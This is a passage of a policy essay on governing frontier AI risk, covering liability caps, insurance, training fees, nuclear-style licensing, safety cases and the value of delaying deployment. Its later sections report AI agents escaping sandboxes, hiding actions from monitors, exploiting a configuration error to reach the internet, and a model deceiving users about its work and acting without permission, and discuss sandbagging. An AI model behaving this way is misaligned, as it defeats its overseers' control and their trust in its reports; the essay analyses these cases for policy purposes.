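
The effect on safety is harder to establish. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) credits nuclear insurers with careful supervision. American Nuclear Insurers, the only seller of the liability policies, sends specialized engineers to inspect plants and shares their recommendations. A mutual insurer that covers damage to the plants requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry inspects itself. The institute once helped get a utility's two top executives dismissed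 by showing the board and the NRC its unheeded warnings.

However, the NRC also inspects plants, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from insurance. An NRC rule made after Three Mile Island, not Price-Anderson, requires owners to insure the plants themselves. The Act had been in force for 21 years by the time of that accident, yet the operators had not received the warning from Davis-Besse. Some of the Act's charges also gave owners little reason to take care. Trout notes in his paper on uninsurable risks that the government once set fees for its own guarantee by multiplying a plant's maximum power by a fixed rate, so an owner could reduce the fee only by choosing a less powerful plant. The industry pool also charges careful and careless owners the same amount.

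A pool of this kind would be harder to build for AI, because far fewer companies could share the cost. If five developers shared a $15 billion layer equally, each would owe $3 billion after an accident. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, each would owe $200 billion. Investors might also abandon all five companies after such a disaster, just when the companies needed the money.

### Whether to cap liability

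Trout nevertheless thinks that AI developers should have a liability cap, as nuclear plant owners do, as long as the cap is well above what they could pay themselves and they must insure up to it. He reasons that bankruptcy already limits their liability in practice. With a cap of $200 billion and the same 0.01 percent risk, the premium would be at least $20 million a year. That is twice the expected loss of an uninsured developer worth $100 billion, but a fifth of the expected loss to society.

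Trout argues that a much higher cap would probably not make developers more careful, only lead them to build less. But Weil thinks a developer should build less if the risks of its work exceed the benefits, and that a cap shifts the largest risks onto the public. He also doubts the nuclear comparison. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, so developers need a financial reason to find out.

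Weil and supporters of a liability cap disagree partly because they have different goals. A cap makes insurance affordable, which helps ensure that victims of a large but survivable accident get paid. Weil cares more about preventing a catastrophe, and a cap leaves the developer with no financial reason to avoid losses above it.

### The state as the last insurer

A government can borrow and tax, so it can pay for disasters that would bankrupt every insurer. The US federal government spends roughly $7 trillion a year and could absorb a $1 trillion loss, though at great cost. It already backs terrorism insurance, and Allen recommends a similar backstop for catastrophic AI losses that hit many companies at once. A free backstop would add to moral hazard, because developers would keep the profits from risks that taxpayers covered. But as Trout points out in his paper on uninsurable risks, no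 government can credibly promise to refuse help to the victims of a major disaster, so taxpayers bear some of that risk even without a formal backstop.

He therefore proposes that the state charge for it. Any developer that trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power would pay a fee for each training run, and the fee would rise with the estimated risk. The government would estimate the damage from various disasters and ask experts, including the developers, how likely each one was.

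Developers have a reason to give low estimates of the risk, and nobody can check an answer about a disaster that hasn't happened. Trout proposes using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that pays people for giving answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If 30 percent of the experts say the risk is high, but the group predicted on average that only 15 percent would, the experts who gave that answer earn a bonus. People who hold a view tend to expect more agreement with it than others do, so honesty is the best strategy as long as most other respondents are honest too. The government could also reduce the conflict of interest by ignoring a developer's answers when it sets that developer's fee.

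This method rewards honest estimates, even if they are wrong. If all the experts overlook the same danger, their estimates of the risk will be too low, and so will the fee. Trout says the method needs more testing, and that developers who collude could defeat it.

Weil would spend the revenue on safety research, with larger subsidies for projects that several developers support. Under the formula he recommends, a project's total budget is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16 million, of which the state would pay $12 million. If one developer gave $4 million, the state would add nothing. The subsidies address companies' tendency to underfund safety research when their rivals can use the results for free, a problem he says liability cannot solve by itself.

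None of this would compensate anyone for a catastrophe that the state did not survive. Trout notes that governments, too, are judgment-proof against existential risks. A government that expects to bail out victims has a reason to set the fee correctly, because it loses money if the fee is too low, but that reason disappears if the disaster would leave no government to pay and no victims to compensate.

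The fee could still discourage developers from taking the risk, because they would pay it before anything went wrong. But it would then be a tax rather than insurance, and somebody would have to set the rate. Suppose officials valued each of eight billion lives at $10 million, so that human extinction would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. A 0.01 percent risk would justify a fee of $8 trillion, which would amount to a ban because no company could pay it. A one-in-a-million risk would justify a fee of $80 billion, which the richest developers might be able to pay. Officials would in effect be deciding whether a developer could train its model, based on a difference between two probabilities that nobody can measure.

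## Checks before release and powers to stop

An $8 trillion fee would stop a training run without any official having to refuse permission, whereas a before-the-fact rule requires someone to make that decision openly. The rule names a hazard, sets a threshold, requires evidence of which side of it a project falls on, and gives a person or an authority the power to refuse permission.

For the attack on the station, the hazard would be a model that helps amateurs make a chemical agent. Regulators might set the threshold at people with school chemistry getting much further with the model than with a library. The developer could test this by asking one group with the model and another with a library to make a harmless substitute, and an official or a company committee would judge the result. Even a good test won't help if the threshold is in the wrong place, and whoever judges the result may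 disregard good evidence if they would lose money by blocking the release.

### How nuclear regulators decide

Operating a commercial reactor in the United States requires a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose safety goals put a number on acceptable risk. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) explain in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* that, for the average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from reactor accidents should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death that Americans generally face. If accidents of all kinds kill five in 10,000 Americans a year, the goal for people near the plant is at most five in ten million a year. The same 0.1 percent applies to cancer deaths.

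Nobody can observe a risk that small, so engineers use core damage frequency, which is easier to calculate. It measures how often, per year of a reactor's operation, an accident would damage the fuel badly enough to threaten public health if radioactive material escaped. NRC staff proposed a benchmark of one such accident per 10,000 reactor-years (NRC 1997).

Engineers estimate the frequency with a probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into steps. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years. An emergency pump should then start, but it fails one time in 100, and so does its backup. If the pumps fail independently, this sequence damages the core at a rate of

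1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million reactor-years.

But if one pipe break in 1,000 floods both pumps at once, the flood alone damages the core once in a million reactor-years, ten times as often as the independent failures. Analysts repeat this calculation for every accident sequence they can think of and add up the results.

The failure rates for pumps and valves come from operating experience. Siu and colleagues point out that it is roughly right to treat all pumps as alike, but not all reactors. Engineers can therefore study many pump failures even though very few reactors have melted down.

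After the Fukushima accident in 2011, critics said that the calculated rates of core damage were too optimistic. Counts of real accidents worldwide suggested core damage once in every 500 to 10,000 reactor-years, whereas models of American plants gave once in every 10,000 to 250,000. Siu and colleagues reply that the worldwide counts combine very different plants and do not account for decades of improvements. The American record cannot settle the matter, because one core damage accident (Three Mile Island) in about 3,840 reactor-years is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about one in 100,000 and one in 1,250. The typical model estimate, one in 20,000, is inside that range.

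The models can reveal a danger before it causes an accident, but they can't include a sequence of events that nobody has thought of. In 1988 the Commission required plants to withstand a complete loss of alternating current for a set period, because risk assessments had shown how dangerous this would be. It did not wait for a meltdown. But the best-known early assessment treated fires only briefly, and analysts developed detailed fire models after a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975.

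For this reason, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not license reactors on a number alone. In line with its policy, it treats its safety goals as "goals", not limits. When an owner wants to change a plant's licence conditions, staff also check that the plant keeps several independent barriers and generous safety margins. Under NRC guidance, they decide using their own judgment of the whole application.

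Part 53, a new and optional licensing route for advanced nuclear reactors, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. It makes risk assessment central to safety classification and emergency planning, whereas the older rules mostly used it as a supplement, as K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026) explains. It also keeps some fixed limits, and Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) cites a maximum radiation dose of 25 rem over two hours at the edge of the site in the accidents that designers must plan for. Yet the Breakthrough Institute complains in *Part 53* that the rule still contains no single, transparent definition of "safe enough" after half a century of work on the question.

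### What an AI licence could not copy

A regulator who wanted a core damage frequency for AI would first need a list of the ways a model can cause a catastrophe. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop, notes that classical risk assessment assumes engineers can broadly identify and specify failures in advance. In one adaptation for AI, assessors therefore trace paths from a system's characteristics to harm and place each risk in a band, with their assumptions written down, instead of calculating a single probability. The bands make disagreements easier to see, but assessors assign them by judgment, whereas the reactor model uses pump records.

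Developers can measure some failure rates, such as how often Fable 5's new classifier misses the technique it was built to catch. But unlike a pump's failure rate, a classifier's can rise because someone is trying to make it fail. If each new phrasing had an independent 1 percent chance of getting past a classifier, an attacker who tried 100 of them would have a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The developer could close the accounts of people who keep trying, but they might open new ones.

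Reactor models do not solve this problem either. Siu and colleagues note that published uncertainty ranges typically leave out security-related scenarios. The station attack is more like sabotage than a broken pipe, and nuclear regulators handle sabotage with guards, fences and other security requirements.

### Capability thresholds

AI companies have mostly assessed what a model can do rather than estimate the probability of disaster. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that leading developers' policies generally provide for testing models during training, before deployment and afterwards, and for halting if the safeguards are inadequate.

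OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and it must have adequate safeguards before deployment. A model with Critical capability could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and it must also have safeguards during development. OpenAI tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify for tracking, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing risks, and "instantaneous or irremediable".

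That last criterion separates sudden or permanent harms from most of the diffuse harms that platform law covers. OpenAI deals with persuasion outside the framework, through rules on model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. A threshold suits help with a weapon better than it suits political manipulation, which may do little harm in one conversation but a great deal across a hundred million conversations.

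A capability threshold measures only part of the risk. The chance of a station attack depends on how many groups want to carry one out, how much the model helps them, and how often the police stop them. Testers can study how much the model helps, but the other two factors may change while the model stays the same. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) therefore describes thresholds as a stand-in for the likelihood and severity of harm.

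The same paper criticizes inconsistent use of marginal risk, the difference a model makes compared with some baseline. Some companies compare their models with what people can do unaided, and others use different baselines. The choice matters because small increases can add up when each model is compared with the latest one. Suppose each new model raises the risk by 5 percent over the best model already available, and each developer accepts that increase. After ten releases the risk is 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63, times its original level, although no developer accepted an increase of more than 5 percent.

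OpenAI's framework allows a similar drift. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that the overall risk does not rise. OpenAI itself judges whether the risk has risen.

A numerical threshold is easy to check, but it does little to show whether people are safe if the number is arbitrary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 10 percent for quantitative thresholds, even though it had set clear ones for biological and chemical risk and for loss of control. The developer had not explained why its internal benchmark, or a public one called MASK, indicated those dangers.

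InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to cross a limit. The limits would rest largely on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, combined with other tests. Perplexity takes little computation and falls steadily as models improve, but it has no obvious connection to chemical weapons. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect the gains from letting a model reason step by step.

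### Safety cases

A developer can also make a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI companies did. The developer carries the burden of proof, so a lack of evidence counts against it.

A developer's case for a training run might start from the claim that no agent will damage anyone else's computers. The developer would support this with the narrower claims that agents cannot reach the internet, that monitors will detect any that do, and that staff can shut those agents down before they do harm. It would back the first claim with evidence from attempted escapes, the second with recorded alert times and the third with shutdown drills. A critic could then dispute one claim without having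 to dispute the rest.

In September 2026, OpenAI set out how it would make such a case for new training runs. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted that the plan would be enough but thought full implementation would be "miles ahead of where we are today". According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to outside customers.

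OpenAI relies on several layers of protection, including sandboxes (closed computing environments), monitoring and training that makes models less inclined to misbehave. If three layers each failed independently in one run out of 100, all three would fail together in one run out of a million. But a model that is good enough at hacking to leave its sandbox may also be good at hiding from the monitor. If it evades the monitor in half of its escapes, the figure becomes

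1/100 × 1/2 × 1/100 = 1 in 20,000,

which is 50 times as high. This is the nuclear engineer's flooded pump room again, except that the flood is looking for the pumps.

Some evidence suggests that the layers share weaknesses. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet during OpenAI's own tests. The company found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while also hiding from its monitors, but that doesn't rule out routes that take some effort. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in a pilot review earlier that year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found a flaw that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed all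 the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

A safety case also needs a standard to meet. *Safety cases for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper, uses "safe enough" to mean that a system "does not pose unacceptable risk". Somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The American nuclear regulator defined acceptable risk as a fraction of the risks people already face, but no legislature has chosen such a fraction for AI.

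### Who has the power to say no

In most of these arrangements, the developer makes the final decision. The Decoder reports that an internal advisory group at OpenAI assesses the safeguards and management decides. OpenAI now says that a committee of its foundation's board may oversee these decisions. The directors can be more detached than the managers, but they are still responsible for the company that wants to release the model.

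Illinois's SB 315 will introduce independent audits from 2028. An outside auditor can check whether a company has followed its own rules, but judging whether those rules are strong enough is harder without an agreed standard.

The European Commission has had stronger powers since 2 August 2026. Under the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's documents are insufficient or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk to the Union. It can require the developer to reduce the risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. But developers do not need its approval before release, so the Commission has to find a problem before it can intervene. Recalling an open-weight model also achieves little once people have downloaded it.

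The American government showed in June that it could stop a hosted model within hours, when its export control order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. Export control law restricts who may receive a technology, but it doesn't include a safety test that a model could pass. California has proposed emergency shutdowns that would target dangerous models directly.

| Arrangement | Who can say no | When |
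|---|---|---|
| US nuclear licensing | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Before a reactor operates |
| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI's management | Before deployment, and during development at the Critical level |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | After it identifies a problem |
| White House accord | The companies that signed it | When they choose |

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would face embarrassment, but officials could not use it to stop a release.

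### How the companies' checks held up in 2026

In February, Anthropic weakened the main commitment in its scaling policy, which was to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Under the revised policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change is understandable, because a pause by one developer may only hand the lead to a less careful one. But rivals are most likely to be close behind in the kind of race that makes a pause valuable.

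OpenAI stopped work several times. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in July, when staff using a model trained for long tasks saw it fail in ways that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions and then restored limited use.

OpenAI paused training for longer after the intrusion at Hugging Face. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributed the pause to that incident and to early evidence that a model called Astra might have Critical cybersecurity capability. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company halted reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment,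 and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which added an estimated 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

OpenAI then released Astra in stages. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that on 1 September OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical cybersecurity level and said that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Staged release lets a developer learn from a few identifiable users before millions have access. It works only while the developer controls the model, so it would fail if somebody stole the weights.

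Less than three weeks later, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, resuming on 1 October. This was its second emergency halt in about two months, and it followed a security overhaul that should have kept models off the internet. The overhaul evidently had gaps, although OpenAI caught this escape much sooner than the one in July.

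At the end of September, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by thezvi, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also acted without asking users for permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when this might be unsafe. The check worked here, since the tests found a problem and the company acted on it.

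This is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would make a harder choice. Customers don't want an assistant that lies about its work, and thezvi reports that Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. OpenAI also still had a strong product to sell, since GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would hold back a model that customers loved and rivals had already matched if it had a one-in-10,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe.

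InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. The company said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident. The delay shows that a company can slow down after dropping a promise to do so, but outsiders cannot rely on this because the company is free not to do it again.

### When release is too late

The agents that broke into Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and the three organizations in Anthropic's disclosure were all being tested at the time. A licence required only for public release would not have applied to any of them. Testing can itself be dangerous, because a developer has to let a model try to hack something to find out how well it hacks.

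Checks can begin before release, while a model is still being developed. OpenAI's Critical threshold already applies during development, and since the Hugging Face incident the company has decided to train frontier models without live internet access. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a likely serious violation is a false alarm. Pausing within an hour would be much faster than the response in July, when OpenAI's internal alert came eight days after the intrusion began, but software can still do a lot in that time.

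Legal duties have not moved as consistently to earlier stages of development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to match California and EU law, covers models deployed externally but only in some cases models used internally, where they might get around human oversight. Earlier checks also have less evidence to draw on. Before training starts, nobody can test the finished model, so reviewers have to rely on evidence from its predecessors and on the security measures that will surround it. Reviews at several points during training would help, since each could test the model as it then stood.

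### What tests can miss

By the rule of three, testers need to see a model fail a dangerous task about 300 times in a row to conclude that it probably succeeds less than 1 percent of the time. Running that many attempts is easy, but it does not help if the testers forgot to give the model a tool that criminals will have, or if the model deliberately underperforms (sandbagging), which OpenAI lists as an area for research.

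OpenAI concludes that developers should deploy models gradually and learn from use. Its experience in July supports this, because limited internal use revealed failures that the tests had missed, and the company could repair them. But this approach works only if the first failure is survivable, so it is unsuitable for finding out whether a model can guide someone through making a nerve agent.

A developer can act before the evidence is conclusive. When OpenAI found that Astra *might* have Critical capabilities, it extended its strictest monitoring to all of the model's work with tools. Acting early reduces the harm from a missed capability but also restricts some harmless models.

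### Open models a few months behind

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed closed ones by about four months. If that holds, refusing to release a closed model delays general access to its capabilities by only about four months, after which people can download a similar model without the safeguards. If unrestricted access to a capability carried a 3 percent annual chance of a catastrophic attack, a four-month delay would avert about one percentage point of risk. That reduction is worth having, but the delay would not reduce the risk after it ends.

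The usefulness of the delay depends on what defenders can do with it. While testing its own defences, OpenAI found a security flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used in a lot of web software. Brotli's maintainers had corrected the underlying error in February without realizing it was a security problem, and they released a new version only after OpenAI told them. A few months are enough to repair many flaws like this one, provided users install the update. There is no equivalent fix for people's vulnerability to a chemical agent, though police and hospitals could make some preparations.

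In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that monitoring the leading developers also lets governments see early what many more people will soon be able to do. Checks on these developers also address accidents inside their laboratories. An agent that escaped during training would do the same damage whether or not an open model later caught up.

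The remaining option is to check open models before release, when regulators can still block them. But California or EU regulators could not stop a developer in Beijing from releasing a model, and Z.ai, which makes the open model that Hugging Face used in July, is based there.

### Incumbents and delay

Compliance costs weigh most on small companies. If a safety case costs $20 million to prepare, that is 0.04 percent of annual revenue for a developer earning $50 billion and 20 percent for one earning $100 million. Ball warns that fixed thresholds make this worse over time, because today's frontier models soon become ordinary and the rules start to apply to small firms. He also notes that thresholds designed before reasoning models appeared would have missed many of them, so the same rule can cover too many models and still miss the important ones.

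Ball would regulate the companies at the frontier instead of individual models. He thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly, so he prefers competing private certifiers that the government would authorize and oversee. A developer that chose to meet a certifier's standards would receive protection from tort liability when customers misuse its models.

The protection from lawsuits is the most questionable part of the bargain. The station attack is a case of customer misuse, so the victims might be unable to sue a certified developer even if the certifier had overlooked something. Certifiers that compete for customers also have a reason to be lenient. Ball includes safeguards against this, and government could withdraw a lax certifier's authorization, but it would need enough expertise to recognize the laxity before a disaster. An industry-run body raises a similar worry. Google, OpenAI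 and Anthropic plan to set up a standards authority by early 2027, thezvi reports, and all three would benefit from standards that smaller rivals could not afford to meet.

Delay also deprives the public of any good the model would have done in that time. If a model would help researchers develop a treatment that saves 1,000 lives a year, a six-week delay would mean about 115 more deaths. The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, but a licensing agency with a backlog might take much longer. Decision deadlines and exemptions for models well below the frontier would limit the harm, and a regulator could allow medical uses while it examined the model's cyber functions. Whether the remaining delay is justified depends partly on how much the regulator would learn during it.

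Companies also fear delay because their competitors may not wait. OpenAI says that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Altman and Brockman argue that under common standards, companies would no longer be at a disadvantage for taking more precautions. Their December proposal does not settle how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments would have. OpenAI published perplexity figures to get the proposal started, but outsiders cannot verify them because they come from the company's internal code.

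## How irreversibility changes the value of waiting

Patients who die while a regulator holds back a useful model are lost as permanently as people killed in an attack. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. Someone who plays tennis for an afternoon instead of working can't get those working hours back. If a government delays an oil project in Alaska by five years, nobody gets the oil when they otherwise would have. Calling a harm irreversible therefore means little unless one specifies what cannot be recovered.

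Sunstein finds two narrower meanings of irreversibility useful. One is a loss of flexibility, when a decision rules out choices that people may want once they know more. The other is the loss of something unique, such as a species, that money cannot replace, even though its value is finite. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up flexibility at once, even if nobody ever misuses them. The four hundred deaths in the station attack are the second kind of loss, even if many choices remain open afterwards. The restaurant owner's lost bookings are neither kind, since money can replace them and the network can still delete the post.

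Sunstein uses both meanings of irreversibility, the loss of flexibility and the loss of something unique, to give more content to the precautionary principle. That principle holds that protective action need not wait for proof of harm. Only the loss of flexibility leads to a calculation, and it supports paying what he calls an "irreversibility premium" to keep choices open. Uniqueness affects how people should think about a loss but does not by itself imply a policy.

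### What an open choice is worth

Suppose a town wants to flood a valley to make a reservoir, which would be worth $10 million if built this year and $9 million if built next year. Botanists will finish surveying the valley in a year. There is a 75 percent chance that the valley is ordinary land worth $2 million, and a 25 percent chance that it contains rare plants that make it worth $22 million. The valley's expected value is $7 million, so building now brings an expected gain of $3 million.

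Waiting is better. If the valley turns out to be ordinary, the town builds next year and gains $7 million. If it is rare, the town leaves it alone and loses nothing. The expected gain from waiting is 0.75 × $7 million, or $5.25 million. A town that compared only the average costs and benefits of building would destroy the valley before learning whether it was rare.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described this effect in a 1974 paper on the development of natural areas. Their option value is the amount that the prospect of information adds to the value of waiting. Here it is $3.25 million, because without the survey the town would gain only $2 million by building next year. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) distinguishes option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole. The value of information is $2.25 million here, because without a survey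 the town would build at once and gain $3 million.

Waiting can be worthwhile even if the town is not averse to risk, but only if the botanists carry out their survey and the results could change the town's decision to build. Otherwise, the town would lose a year of water and gain nothing. A pause in AI development likewise has option value only if someone uses the time to learn something that could change the decision.

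### When only use reveals the harm

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models a case in which people discover the harms of AI only by using it, so they cannot learn about those harms without risking some of them.

Suppose schools can use AI tutors over two periods. If every school uses them, they bring a benefit b in each period. With probability m they are harmful, perhaps because pupils stop learning to write, and universal use then also does damage d in each period, where d is greater than b. A planner chooses the share x of schools that adopt the tutors in the first period. If the tutors are harmful, the chance that anyone finds out before the second period is also x, so use in a tenth of schools has a one-in-ten chance of revealing the harm. A dollar in the second period counts for k times as much as a dollar in the first.

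Suppose b is $1 billion, d is $5 billion and k is 0.9. If there were nothing to learn, the planner would adopt the tutors whenever b exceeded md, that is, when m was below 20 percent.

Now suppose that use reveals harm and that schools can easily drop the tutors. Full adoption brings b − md on average in the first period. In the second, the schools stop if the tutors have turned out to be harmful, and otherwise they gain b. The total is

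b − md + k(1 − m)b,

which is positive if

m < (1 + k)b/(d + kb) = 1.9/5.9 ≈ 0.32.

The planner should therefore accept some losses in order to learn. If m is 30 percent, the first period loses $500 million on average, but the second gains 0.9 × 0.7 × $1 billion, or $630 million. (Gans's January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, which would raise the bound to 0.46. The draft's own payoff, used here, requires a plus.)

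If schools cannot go back, perhaps because they have dismissed teachers, the planner's expected payoff becomes

(x + k)(b − md) + km(d − b)x(1 − x),

provided that the remaining schools adopt the tutors when no harm appears. The first term is the expected result without any learning. The second is the value of learning. It multiplies the chance of discovering harm (mx) by the share of schools still free to stay out (1 − x) and the net damage they avoid (d − b), discounted by k.

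Faster adoption makes a discovery more likely but leaves fewer schools to benefit from it. When m is 20 percent, the first term is zero, and x(1 − x) is largest when half the schools adopt. If no harm appears in that half, the probability that the tutors are harmful falls from 20 to 11 percent, which is low enough for the other half to adopt them too. The table gives the best first-period adoption for other probabilities, calculated from the two payoffs.

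| Probability of harm (m) | Nothing to learn | Use reveals harm, reversible | Use reveals harm, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full | Full | Full |
| 15% | Full | Full | 73% |
| 20% | Break-even | Full | 50% |
| 23% | None | Full | 41% |
| 30% | None | Full | None |
| 35% | None | None | None |

Full adoption is the best choice up to about 32 percent if schools can reverse it, but only up to about 12 percent if they cannot. But some adoption can be better than none even when it is irreversible. At 23 percent, a planner who could learn nothing would reject the tutors, while one who can learn only from use should put them in two-fifths of schools, even though it can never remove them.

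Gans assumes that the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of schools using AI tutors, so the planner must put tutors in many schools to have a good chance of discovering it. A trial in a few hundred schools could probably show whether tutors harm pupils' writing, so the planner would not need to put them in half the country's schools. But a trial that size could not show what happens to universities and employers when nearly every pupil has had an AI tutor. Gans's assumption is more accurate for such harms, which depend on how many people use the technology.

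### When time reveals the harm

Suppose now that the results of a laboratory study will arrive before the second period, and that the study has a 50 percent chance of detecting any harm. The probability of harm is 15 percent and adoption is irreversible. Full adoption in the first period would bring an expected benefit of $250 million. But it would also commit schools that the planner might have kept out after seeing the results, at an expected cost of 0.9 × 0.15 × 0.5 × $4 billion, or $270 million. The planner should therefore wait for the results before putting the tutors in any school. When the harm could be discovered only through use, the best choice at the same probability was to put the tutors in 73 percent of schools.

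Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, make an assumption much like the laboratory's. In their model, society learns about a possible disaster over time, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many industries have adopted the technology. They find that the best path of adoption is "gradual and typically convex", meaning it usually starts slowly and accelerates.

An example in Acemoglu and Lensman's 2023 working paper starts with a 20 percent chance that the technology will lead to a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half the industries using the technology then cannot abandon it. Each year without a disaster lowers the probability slightly, to about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40. By the same formula, the four years without a disaster since ChatGPT's release would have lowered it only from 20 to 17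 percent.

Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises annual growth from 2 to 2.6 percent, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 percent. The more productive technology should be adopted more slowly because, in the model, damage is proportional to productivity, so the possible disaster is also larger. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, where a few years of delay hardly reduce them.

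These numbers depend heavily on the assumption about learning. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the disaster arrives on the same date however widely the technology is used, but it damages only the industries that use it, so a society that had adopted nothing would learn about the danger without suffering any damage. They describe this assumption as a simplification and note that early adoption might increase the risk or help society learn. Gans recommends speed largely because he makes the opposite assumption, that a society can learn about the danger only by adopting the technology.

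Neither assumption suits every harm. Gans argues that laboratories can find the direct effects of a technology but not those that depend on how people and markets respond to it. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but change behaviour once millions use it. Studying misinformation and job losses before release has limited value for the same reason. A model's ability to help amateurs make a chemical agent is a direct effect, so the developer can measure it before release, and deployment would add little useful knowledge. On this evidence, the case for learning by deployment is strongest for diffuse harms and weakest for weapons.

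Waiting produces little information unless researchers use the time to study the risks. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first decide whether an algorithm can be released immediately or must go through a sandbox, or limited trial. After a trial, the regulator would use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the algorithm. They find that this works better than a tax on expected harm, because a regulator cannot observe what developers believe about the risks.

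In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, published in The Namibian, Gans recommends small experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage, rather than releasing everything at once. He also recommends making adoption more reversible. For example, schools could keep enough teachers to manage without AI tutors. In his paper, he also supports funding several kinds of AI, because the option to abandon a harmful one is worth little if there is nothing to replace it.

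### A cap that rises with knowledge

Most technologies reveal their effects through both use and time. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a firm that learns as it scales up a technology and also as time passes at a given scale, for instance because a side effect takes years to appear. They assume that:

- the firm can increase the scale of the technology but never reduce it;
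- the technology is either good for society, so that more of it is better, or bad, so that more of it is worse;
- the firm is more willing to gamble than society, because it escapes some of the harm or captures an outsized share of the gains;
- the firm knows at least as much as the regulator.

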